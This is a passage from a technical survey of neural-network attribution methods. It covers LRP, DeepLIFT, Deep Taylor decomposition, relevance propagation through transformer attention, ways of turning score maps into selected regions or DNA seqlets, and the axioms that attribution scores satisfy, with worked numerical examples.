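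*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. These choices are based largely on experience.

### The saturated network

The saturated network from the DeepLIFT section shows how LRP can fail without an explicit reference. The network computes $h = \max(0, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$ and $y = 1 - h$. With both inputs at 1, $h$ is 0 and $y$ is 1, so LRP starts with a relevance of 1. In the weighted sum at $y$, $h$ contributes 0 and the bias contributes 1. The bias therefore receives all the relevance, and $h$ and both inputs receive 0, whereas DeepLIFT gave each input 0.5.

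The basic rule works well on the same network before it saturates. At (0.4, 0.4), $h$ is 0.2 and $y$ is 0.8. The rule passes −0.2 to $h$ and then 0.4 to each input, so the input scores add up to the output. At (0.6, 0.6), the output reaches its maximum of 1, but both input scores drop to 0.

The rule fails here because it measures $h$ from zero. DeepLIFT compares $h$ with its value on the blank input, so it captures the fall from 1 to 0 that raises the output. LRP doesn't use the blank input, so it assigns no contribution to an inactive unit.

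Bach and colleagues mention the option of redistributing the bias's share equally among a unit's inputs. Doing this at both units of the saturated network gives each input 0.5. But it also gives a share to inputs that added nothing to the sum, such as the five black pixels in the toy image. Each of that image's nine pixels would receive one ninth of the bias's −1.

### When LRP equals gradient times input

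In a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, provided $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The proof by Ancona and colleagues rewrites the rule as a modified gradient. Let $x_j = f(z_j)$ be the output of unit $j$, and write its relevance as $R_j = x_j m_j$. The basic rule then becomes

$$m_i = \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,m_j .$$

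This is the chain rule for gradients, except that the ratio $f(z_j)/z_j$ replaces the derivative $f'(z_j)$. For a ReLU, both equal 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not.

The ratio of a unit's output to its weighted sum is DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier with both reference values set to zero. At the input, LRP multiplies by the feature's value, whereas DeepLIFT multiplies by its difference-from-reference. LRP therefore uses a reference of zero for every feature and hidden unit.

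An all-zero input produces those zeros throughout the network only if the network has no biases and $f(0) = 0$. Ancona and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero reference. Biases make the two methods' scores differ, which is why the centre pixel of the toy image scores 3 with LRP but 2.4 with DeepLIFT.

The condition on $f(0)$ matters in practice. A sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio $f(z)/z$ is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. In networks with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU), Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule concentrated relevance on a few features and produced no meaningful map. They suspect these very large ratios are the cause.

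### Deep Taylor decomposition and its root points

Montavon and colleagues derived some of the LRP rules from Taylor expansions, which approximate a function by its slope at a chosen point. If the function is zero at that point, called a root point $\tilde{x}$, the expansion divides the output among the features:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) .$$

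The root point is a reference input. Montavon and colleagues give as a good example a photograph in which only the building to be detected is blurred. Finding such points for a deep network takes a lot of computation. Bach and colleagues add that a nearby root point may look just like the original image, which would make the difference between the two uninformative.

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by choosing a separate root point for every unit, among the possible values of that unit's own inputs. For an active ReLU unit, this is a point where the weighted sum has just fallen to zero. The unit is linear between that point and the actual input, so the expansion is exact. Montavon and colleagues describe three ways of choosing the point, each of which leads to a rule:

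- The $w^2$ rule takes the nearest root, with no limit on the input values. Each input's share is proportional to its squared weight.
- The $z^+$ rule is for inputs that cannot be negative, such as the outputs of ReLUs. It scales down the inputs with positive weights and leaves the others unchanged. The result is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.
- The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule is for pixels, which have a lowest and a highest possible value. It moves pixels with positive weights toward the lowest value and pixels with negative weights toward the highest.

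The toy network has one ReLU unit connected directly to the pixels, so its root points are images:

| | Bar (top, centre, bottom) | Stray pixel | Each black side pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual image | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $w^2$ root | 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| $w^2$ scores | 0.8, 1.8, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $z^+$ root | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| $z^+$ scores | 1.33, 2, 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ root | 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 |
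| $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ scores | 0.73, 1.09, 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

All three sets of scores add up to 4. The $w^2$ root contains a pixel brighter than white, which no real image could have. The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ root makes the bar darker and its surroundings lighter, so both receive positive scores. With DeepLIFT, the black reference highlighted the bar and the white reference highlighted the surroundings. The choice of rule has the same kind of effect here, but the user cannot tell from the software's settings that it is a choice of reference.

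The derivation requires biases to be zero or negative, because otherwise a suitable root may not exist. The saturated network, whose output is $y = 1 - h$, breaks this condition. The $z^+$ rule needs a root with $h$ left at 0, but the only root is at $h = 1$, which is the value DeepLIFT records for $h$ on the zero reference. Expanding at that point would pass the whole output to $h$.

Montavon and colleagues proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, their rules conserve relevance and keep it non-negative. In deeper networks, a unit's relevance depends on all the layers above it and has no simple formula, so they use a simplified model of that dependence. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) turns these results into a procedure with one rule for hidden layers and a choice of two for the first layer, depending on the type of input.

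*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) derives the epsilon rule in a similar way by expanding each layer at zero, although zero is a root of a weighted sum only if the bias is zero. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to fourteen methods, including DeepLIFT, by adding the higher-order terms of the expansion. It groups the alpha-beta rule with RevealCancel because both separate positive from negative effects, although the alpha-beta rule uses proportions fixed in advance, while RevealCancel measures each effect on the unit's output.

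### Why transformers break conservation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares queries with keys, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values:

$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV ,$$

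where $d$ is the length of a key vector. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts a mean from the activations and divides them by their standard deviation.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that gradient times input does not generally conserve relevance through attention heads or layer normalization. Attention is difficult because its weights and values both depend on the tokens. For a simple product $ab$, gradient times input gives $ab$ to each factor, which doubles the total. In an attention head, the surplus or shortfall depends on how strongly the matching scores covary with the token vectors.

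Layer normalisation loses relevance instead. If $\delta$ is the small constant that keeps its denominator above zero, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\delta + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i) .$$

With a variance of 1 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance gets through. This is because the sum of gradient times input measures the effect of changing all the centred activations in proportion. Doubling them, for example, also doubles their standard deviation, so the output barely changes.

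Ali and colleagues' remedy, known as CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. Both operations then become linear, and the basic rule applies. For attention it reads

$$R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}),$$

where $i$ and $j$ are tokens and $p$ is an entry of the value vector. In code, this takes only a few changes that stop gradients from flowing through the constants, followed by ordinary gradient times input. All relevance travels through the values, and none reaches the queries or keys through the attention weights. The scores therefore show which information the head passed on, but not why it attended to those tokens.

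### How AttnLRP passes relevance through attention

CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the attention weights, even when they affect the output. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with logits of 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens' values are single numbers, 4 and 0, so the head's output is 3. CP-LRP assigns all 3 to the first token's value, although equal weights would have reduced the output to 2.

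Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to include this effect. It gives half of the relevance of each product to each factor. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write the rule as

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}),$$

with a stabiliser in the denominators that is omitted here. They also show that such a split can depend on the order in which a network multiplies three factors. The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax:

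$$R(Z_{ji}) = Z_{ji}\Big(R(A_{ji}) - A_{ji}\sum_k R(A_{jk})\Big) .$$

Finally, the query and the key each receive half of the relevance of every product that makes up a logit.

In the example, the first token's value and its attention weight each receive 1.5. From the weight's 1.5, the softmax rule gives the first logit 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.41, and the second logit 0. The query and the first key then receive about 0.21 each, and the remaining 1.09 of the weight's 1.5 does not reach any token.

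Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss. A softmax over $N$ tokens returns weights of $1/N$ even when all logits are zero, so part of its output does not come from the logits. They regard that part as a hidden bias, which absorbs relevance as an ordinary bias does. Ali and colleagues had aimed for strict conservation, as had an earlier method for translation models from *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). The earlier method also expands the softmax but divides the constant term equally among the inputs. According to Achtibat and colleagues, most variants that enforce conservation can become numerically unstable.

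Arras and colleagues proved that AttnLRP's softmax rule is gradient times input applied to that layer. A logit of zero therefore always gets a score of zero, even if it is well below or above the other logits. They also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on sentences where the subject determines the verb form. AttnLRP located the subject better in BERT and Llama 3 models but worse in GPT-2 models, and they could not explain the difference.

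### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Newer work by Arras and colleagues makes LRP easier to run. It shows that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, needs only a modified gradient times input. To halve the relevance of a product, the software treats half of the product as a constant, which halves the gradient without changing the output. On BERT-base and a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters, this implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. Arras and colleagues also recommend checking that the scores add up to the logit when all the model's biases are set to zero, apart from any relevance absorbed by layers such as the softmax.

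Existing LRP software needs new rules or a modified copy of the model for each new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias addressed this problem with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in the computation graphs of 15 models, including speech and state-space models, without model-specific code.

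The main obstacle was that deep learning frameworks store only the values they need for gradients. The gradient of $a + b$ does not depend on $a$ or $b$, so the framework discards both, but LRP needs them to split the relevance. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones, then completes the split.

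For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. If $5 + (-3)$ has a relevance of 2, the terms get 1.25 and 0.75, where the basic rule would give 5 and −3. This avoids division by a small sum, but the −3 gets positive relevance even though it lowered the result.

Other researchers changed the rules for transformers. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing methods violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, replace AttnLRP's equal halves with adjustable weights for the query, key and value paths. They keep AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax, which they acknowledge breaks conservation.

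*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes backward methods as games between two players. A marker starts at the output and moves toward the input, with the players choosing its route. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. In one version of the game, with both players at equilibrium, the discounted frequency of visits to each input gives the gradient. In another, it gives the alpha-beta scores for ReLU networks, with $\varepsilon$ acting as an option to stop. The second version covers all values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whereas Deep Taylor decomposition had justified only $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

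The game also leads to new rules, such as lowering a "temperature" parameter to concentrate relevance on the strongest paths. For transformers, the paper's method keeps the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. On one vision transformer, using the full gradient through the attention blocks instead reduced a measure of how well the scores localised the object from 0.711 to 0.624.

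## How scores are turned into selected regions

DeepLIFT and LRP return a signed score for every input value. To turn these scores into a region, the user has to combine the scores for each pixel or letter, decide whether their signs matter, perhaps smooth them, set a cut-off, and join the positions that pass it. Each step can change the region, and software defaults often determine how it is done.

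A track of twelve scores, as a very short piece of DNA might have, is enough to compare the options:

```
position   1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8     9     10   11   12
score      0.1  0    0.2  1.0  1.4  0.9  0.1  -0.6  -0.5  0    0.3  0.1
```

The positive scores add up to 4.1 and the negative ones to −1.1, so the output is 3.0 above its value on the reference.

### Channels and signs

A pixel in a colour image has three scores, one per colour channel. If they are 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, their sum is 0.2 and their largest absolute value is 0.6. Taking the largest absolute value prevents scores of opposite sign from cancelling but, unlike summing, does not preserve summation-to-delta. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, ranks pixels by their largest absolute channel value for some tests, but keeps all the signed scores from the same map when it checks how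 well they predict changes in the logit.

Keeping only high positive scores selects the evidence for the target output, which in the example is the peak at positions 4 to 6. Ranking by absolute value selects the positions that changed the output most, including positions 8 and 9, which lowered it. An outline drawn around these positions mixes evidence for and against the class. TF-MoDISco, which groups high-scoring stretches of DNA into motifs, separates the two after selection. According to the description of tfmodisco-lite, a faster rewrite, the program extracts stretches with high absolute scores and then divides them into positive and negative groups.

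### Cut-offs relative to the scores themselves

Four families of cut-off use only the scores on the map. With $s_i$ as the score at position $i$, they are:

- Fraction of the maximum: keep position $i$ if $s_i \ge \alpha \max_j s_j$.
- Multiple of the mean: keep it if $s_i \ge \alpha \bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the mean score.
- Top $k$ or top per cent: keep a fixed number or percentage of the highest-ranked positions. The DeepLIFT test that erases pixels from handwritten digits limits its selection in this way.
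- Share of positive relevance: add positions from the highest score downward until they hold a chosen share of the sum of all positive scores.

On the example track they select the following positions:

| Rule | Cut-off | Positions selected |
|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum | 0.7 | 4–6 |
| 20% of the maximum | 0.28 | 4–6, 11 |
| Twice the mean | 0.5 | 4–6 |
| Top quarter | 3 positions | 4–6 |
| Top five | 5 positions | 3–6, 11 |
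| Top five by absolute value | 5 positions | 4–6, 8, 9 |
| 90% of positive relevance | 3.69 out of 4.1 | 3–6, 11 |

The three highest scores make up 80% of the positive relevance. Reaching 90% requires adding positions 11 and 3, which score only 0.3 and 0.2.

Outliers also affect the rules differently. If position 5 scored 4.0 instead of 1.4, half the maximum would be 2.0 and positions 4 and 6 would no longer be selected, but the top five positions would stay the same. Thresholds set at a multiple of the mean have a different weakness on signed scores, because positive and negative values cancel. If a track's scores add up to zero, every such threshold is zero.

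Rescaling can also change which positions are selected. Some software maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1 before applying the cut-off. On the example track, this turns a score of zero into 0.3, so a cut-off of 0.25 selects every position except 8 and 9. Without rescaling, a cut-off at a quarter of the maximum would have selected only positions 4 to 6.

### Smoothing and joining

Single scores are often noisy, so many programs add or average them over a sliding window before applying the cut-off. Sums over three neighbouring positions give the example track ten windows:

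| Window | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–6 | 5–7 | 6–8 | 7–9 | 8–10 | 9–11 | 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Half the maximum is now 1.65. Three windows pass this threshold, and together they cover positions 3 to 7, two more than the same rule selected without smoothing. The scores also depend on whether the program takes absolute values before or after summing. The window at 6–8 sums to 0.4 because 0.9 and −0.6 nearly cancel, but it would sum to 1.6 if the program took absolute values first.

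The positions that pass may form several separate pieces. TF-MInDi is a package that compares high-scoring stretches of DNA with known motifs, and its *tfmindi.pp.extract_seqlets* documentation lists several ways to form these stretches. One uses two thresholds, a high one to start a region and a lower one to extend it. With thresholds of 1.0 and 0.2 on the example track, a region would start at positions 4 and 5 and grow to 3–6. Position 11 would stay out even though it scores higher than position 3, because it has no strong neighbour. The same method has a setting for merging regions across short gaps, 2 by default. If a program selected positions 4–6 and 8–9 by absolute value and then merged them, it would report 4–9 as one region that contains opposing evidence.

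Other methods in the package compare a window with its surroundings, or choose the cut-off that best separates the scores into low and high groups. Another fits known motifs directly to the scores, without applying a cut-off to the track.

### Fitting a box

Some uses of a score map require a box around an object. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, compared three ways to threshold the map on about 50,000 photographs. Value thresholding rescales the map from 0 to 1 and keeps the pixels above $\alpha$. Energy thresholding keeps the most salient pixels that together hold a share $\alpha$ of the map's total. Mean thresholding keeps the pixels above $\alpha$ times the mean. They fitted a box to the selected pixels and compared it with the true box, requiring an intersection over union of 0.5.

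For each rule and each scoring method, they searched for the best $\alpha$ on held-out images:

| Scoring method | Value | Energy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map from a late layer) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Learned mask | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The learned mask, the paper's own method, searches for the smallest area that must be blurred to suppress the class. Its best box came from keeping 95% of the map's total score, while the gradient's came from keeping only 10%, probably because gradient maps scatter over the background. A cut-off tuned for one scoring method can therefore be far off for another. Tuning also requires images with known boxes, which most people who want an explanation do not have.

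A box drawn around the selected positions can include many that the cut-off excluded. In the example, the smallest interval containing the positions that hold 90% of the positive relevance runs from 3 to 11, so it includes both strongly negative scores. A single distant position accounts for most of the interval's extra length.

### Choosing image regions first

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) reverses the order for images by drawing candidate regions before scoring them. It divides the image into segments that tend to follow visible edges, and does this six times, with settings from fine to coarse, so that the result depends less on any one division. It ignores segments smaller than 20 pixels and expands the others by 5 pixels, because the scores on the two sides of an edge often belong together.

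The pixel scores come from integrated gradients with a black and a white reference. Any pixel's distances from the two add up to 1, so brightness alone cannot rule a pixel out. The method then starts with an empty selection $M$ and repeatedly adds the segment $s$ with the highest score per unit of new area:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i ,$$

where $A_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment not yet selected. For their published results, Kapishnikov and colleagues used the whole enlarged selection in place of the new part, though they note that the new part alone can work better. The order in which segments enter gives a ranking, which the user cuts at a chosen share of the image area, such as 5%.

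If the example track were divided into four segments of three positions each, their mean scores would be 0.1, 1.1, −0.33 and 0.13. Selecting a quarter of the area would keep positions 4–6. Selecting half would add positions 10–12, which have the second-highest mean despite their low scores. The selection also depends on where the segment boundaries fall. If one segment covered positions 3–5 and the next covered 6–8, the method would choose 3–5 first and leave out position 6.

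Adding the scores within a region lets opposite signs cancel, which is useful when another object competes with the target. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Kapishnikov and colleagues found both positive and negative pixel scores for "cat" on each animal. The total was positive in the cat's box and negative in the dog's. They also built two-pixel functions in which both pixels mattered equally near the actual input. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels a score of zero, but the two scores always added to 1.

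*Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) notes that other score maps can replace integrated gradients. The study ranks the segments by mean score and displays the top 1% to 5%.

### How TF-MoDISco selects seqlets

In genomics, the selected stretches are called seqlets. TF-MoDISco clusters them, so it can select too many at first and discard some later. For each output of the model, Shrikumar and colleagues first add up the scores in a window that moves along the sequence one letter at a time. They then compare these sums with a null distribution, which represents the sums that would occur without any real pattern.

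The user can supply this null by scoring shuffled sequences that preserve the frequencies of adjacent letter pairs. Otherwise, the program assumes that small sums are mostly noise and fits a Laplace curve, which falls off exponentially from its peak. It shifts the sums so that their most common value is zero and treats the positive and negative sides separately. On the positive side, noise exceeds a value $s$ with probability $e^{-\lambda s}$. If a fraction $q$ of the positive sums lies below $s_q$, this implies

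$$\lambda_q = \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{s_q}.$$

The program calculates $\lambda_q$ at every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th and keeps the largest, which gives the steepest curve. If the median is 0.5 and the 95th percentile is 4, for example, they give $\lambda$ values of 1.39 and 0.75. Noise would exceed 3 in about 1.6% of windows under the first value and about 11% under the second. The high percentiles probably contain real signal, so fitting the curve there would treat signal as noise. An earlier version had this problem, and Kundaje Lab's *Releases* describes its Laplace curve as often lying above the actual distribution.

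To set the cut-off, the program labels windows from the null 0 and actual windows 1, and gives the two groups equal total weight. Isotonic regression then fits a curve $p(s)$ that never falls as the sums become more extreme. The quantity $1 - p(s)$ estimates the share of windows at that score that come from the null. The cut-off is the smallest score at which this share falls to the target false discovery rate. With a target of 0.2, actual windows must be four times as common at the cut-off as equally weighted null windows. The equal weighting amounts to assuming that half of all windows are noise. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the exact assumption less important because the user can adjust the target.

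The program used to compare all windows above a cut-off at once, so strong windows could hide a high error rate among those that barely passed. The regression avoids this by estimating the error rate at each score. According to Kundaje Lab, the same release raised the default target from 0.05 to 0.2 because the stricter value tended to miss weak binding sites even when the null distribution fitted well.

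A further rule can override the cut-off set by the false discovery rate. By default, between 3% and 20% of all windows must pass. If the percentage falls outside this range, the program ranks the windows by absolute value and moves the cut-off just far enough to reach the nearer limit. The user can apply the limits to positive and negative windows separately.

Finally, the program takes the passing window with the largest absolute sum in each sequence, extends it by a fixed flank on both sides, and records it as a seqlet. It discards every remaining window that would overlap this seqlet by more than 50% once extended, and repeats until no windows are left. When seqlets from different model outputs overlap by more than 50%, it keeps the one that scored higher for its own output.

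In the example track, the windows are three positions wide, the cut-off is 0.8 in either direction and the flank is one position. The first seqlet comes from the window at 4–6 and covers 3–7, which removes the windows at 2–4, 3–5 and 5–7. The next largest sum, −1.1 at 8–10, gives a negative seqlet covering 7–11 and removes the window at 7–9. However, six of the ten windows pass this cut-off, three times the permitted 20%. Under the default limits, only the windows at 4–6 and 3–5 would pass, so there would be no negative seqlet.

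### tangermeme's recursive rule

Schreiber designed a simpler procedure for users who want the seqlets themselves. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) defines a seqlet as a span whose total score is significantly high and whose inner spans, down to a minimum length, all have significantly high scores too. Tangermeme's *seqlet* documentation lists a default p-value threshold of 0.01 and default lengths of 4 to 25 letters.

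The null comes from the scores of the sequences under study. The program sorts them into 1,000 bins by default and records the frequency $f(l)$ of each bin $l$. For spans of $t$ letters, it then calculates the distribution of the sum of $t$ scores drawn independently at random:

$$A_t(k) = \sum_l A_{t-1}(k-l)\, f(l), \qquad A_1 = f .$$

The p-value of an actual span is the probability that such a random sum would be at least as high as the span's own sum. The program goes through the permitted spans from longest to shortest and keeps each one that satisfies the rule and does not overlap a span already kept.

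For the example track, a minimum length of 2 and a threshold of 0.05 are more suitable. If the twelve scores also supply the null, the spans around the peak have these p-values:

| Span | Sum | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 2.4 | 0.021 |
| 5–6 | 2.3 | 0.035 |
| 4–6 | 3.3 | 0.009 |
| 6–7 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 4–7 | 3.4 | 0.025 |

The span 4–7 has a higher sum than 4–6 and would pass on its own, but it contains 6–7, which fails, so the seqlet is 4–6. Without the condition on inner spans, a span with a few high-scoring letters could pass the threshold even if it also included a long run of unimportant letters beside them.

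A binning error can keep p-values too high in large runs. TF-MInDi's *Changelog* describes such an error in code taken from tangermeme, which kept the lowest bin in the tail of the null distribution. As a result, no p-value could fall below $f(0)^4$, where $f(0)$ is the fraction of scores in the lowest bin and 4 is the minimum seqlet length. One extreme score can widen the bins so much that most other scores fall in the lowest one. With 74% of scores there, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.3. Users of large datasets got no seqlets until they raised the threshold to that level, and then almost everything passed.

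The treatment of negative scores has also changed. The current tangermeme function finds only positive seqlets, and its documentation suggests running it on absolute values to get the negative ones. TF-MInDi adopted this approach in version 2.0.0. By default, it smooths the track, scales each sequence by its 99th percentile, and applies the recursive rule to the absolute values.

### Three planted motifs

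tangermeme's *Tutorial A4* compares the two procedures on a random sequence of 2,000 letters with three known motifs inserted near the middle: two copies of the binding pattern for AP-1 and one for YY1. The scores come from DeepLIFT with 20 shuffled references, applied to a model called Beluga.

The recursive rule returned five seqlets. Three lay on the planted motifs, with total scores of 0.45, 0.36 and 0.28. They covered only 4 to 6 letters of motifs that are 9 or 10 letters long, because a few weak letters in a row are enough to make an inner span fail. The other two were negative and very weak, with totals of about −0.02. The tutorial attributes them to a null distribution built from a single sequence with few negative spans. Adding five letters to each side widened the seqlets but didn't change which ones the program found. With a looser threshold of 0.1, the program found the main seqlets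 again, along with other small spans with modest scores.

TF-MoDISco's procedure returned 19 seqlets, each 41 letters long (a 21-letter window with a 10-letter flank on each side). The first three lay on the planted motifs and scored 0.79, 0.69 and 0.62. The fourth scored 0.15, and the tutorial regards it and the rest as false positives. The main cause is that the procedure requires a minimum number of windows to pass. A sequence of this length has 1,980 windows, so about 60 must pass even if only three places matter. Reducing the window to 11 letters produced more weak seqlets, because each strong one then blocked a smaller area around it.

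Later steps in TF-MoDISco filter out many of these extra seqlets. Anyone who uses only the selection step needs a separate filter, and in this example a cutoff at the sharp drop after the third score would work. Schreiber saw similar behaviour on 100 random sequences, each with one planted MYC motif. TF-MoDISco and the recursive rule both called more than the planted site, but TF-MoDISco's seqlets covered much more of the sequences, even when the recursive rule used a permissive threshold of 0.125.

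### Large for this input, or larger than chance

A top-five rule returns five positions on any track, even one of pure noise. Dividing all the example scores by 1,000 would leave every selection in the table of cut-offs unchanged, although the output would then be only 0.003 above its reference value. Such rules select scores that are large relative to the others for the same input, so they select positions even when none stands out.

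A null distribution can let a method select no regions, but what counts as chance depends on how the null is built. Shuffled sequences show how high the same model's scores get when similar letters appear in a random order. TF-MoDISco passes at least 3% of windows, so it can still include windows that score no higher than those in shuffled sequences. tangermeme instead tests whether neighbouring scores add up to more than the same number of scores drawn at random from the same data, so a low p-value means that a span's total is unusually high for these inputs. The test assumes that scores at different positions are independent, but the letters of a motif tend to score high together. It also applies the same threshold to all of the roughly 43,700 spans of 4 to 25 letters in a 2,000-letter sequence, without correcting for their number.

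Testing a region after selecting it introduces another bias. The largest of twelve draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.6, even though the distribution's mean is zero. An ordinary test that ignores the selection would often find such a value significant. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, correct for this with selective inference. They compare the mean brightness of the selected region $M$ with that of the same area in a reference image, such as a healthy brain, and calculate

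$$p = P\big(|T| \ge |T_{\mathrm{obs}}| \;\big|\; M = M_{\mathrm{obs}}\big) ,$$

where $T$ is the difference in mean brightness if the two underlying images do not differ on average there. The condition restricts the comparison to noisy versions of the image that would have led the network to select the same region. (The full method also holds constant some other features of the data to make the calculation feasible.)

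On a brain scan without a tumour, the network's map still highlighted a region. The ordinary p-value for that region was 0.00, while the selective p-value was 0.43. On a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. Miwa and colleagues used class activation maps, which highlight regions using a late layer of the network, but the method also applies to other score maps. It requires normally distributed noise whose size is known or estimated separately. A significant result means that the selected part of the scan differs in brightness from the healthy scan, but doesn't show how much that part contributed to the network's output.

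## What has been proved about these scores

A threshold selects the parts of the input with the highest scores, so a selected region is only as good as those scores. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty explanation from a faulty model or from unnatural test images, so they looked for mathematical guarantees instead. They listed properties, called axioms, that a good score should have, and checked which methods have them.

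### The axioms

Let $a_i(f)$ be the score of feature $i$ for a network $f$, with input $x$ and reference $x'$. The main axioms are:

- **Completeness** (summation-to-delta): $\sum_i a_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$.
- **Sensitivity:** if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $a_i(f) \neq 0$.
- **Dummy:** if $f$ does not depend on feature $i$ at all, then $a_i(f) = 0$.
- **Implementation invariance:** if two networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output on every input, then $a_i(f) = a_i(g)$.
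- **Linearity:** $a_i(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha\, a_i(f) + \beta\, a_i(g)$.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes the output, and the two have equal values in $x$ and in $x'$, then $a_i(f) = a_j(f)$.

Integrated gradients satisfies all six. It is a path method, meaning that it adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only path methods, and averages of them, satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance together. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. On any other path, the values of two identical features can differ along part of the way, and if the function changes only on that part, the two features get different scores.

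DeepLIFT and LRP satisfy fewer of them:

| | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | LRP, epsilon rule (ReLU networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes, if no units are multiplied together | No, biases absorb relevance |
| Sensitivity | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Dummy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | No | Yes |

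The last column follows from the equivalence between the epsilon rule and gradient times input. It departs from Sundararajan and colleagues on two points, since they credit LRP with sensitivity and deny it implementation invariance. On sensitivity, their own counterexample to gradients, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, also gives a score of zero under the epsilon rule. On invariance, their evidence is a pair of networks that always agree:

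$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both output 1. The rules from the earlier sections give these scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$:

| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
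| LRP, basic rule | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP, basic rule with biases left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Whether LRP fails here depends on how it treats the bias. DeepLIFT does fail, and it therefore also fails the dummy axiom. A network that computes $f - g$ always outputs zero, but DeepLIFT gives its inputs scores of −0.5 and 0.5.

### DeepLIFT as integrated gradients, one layer at a time

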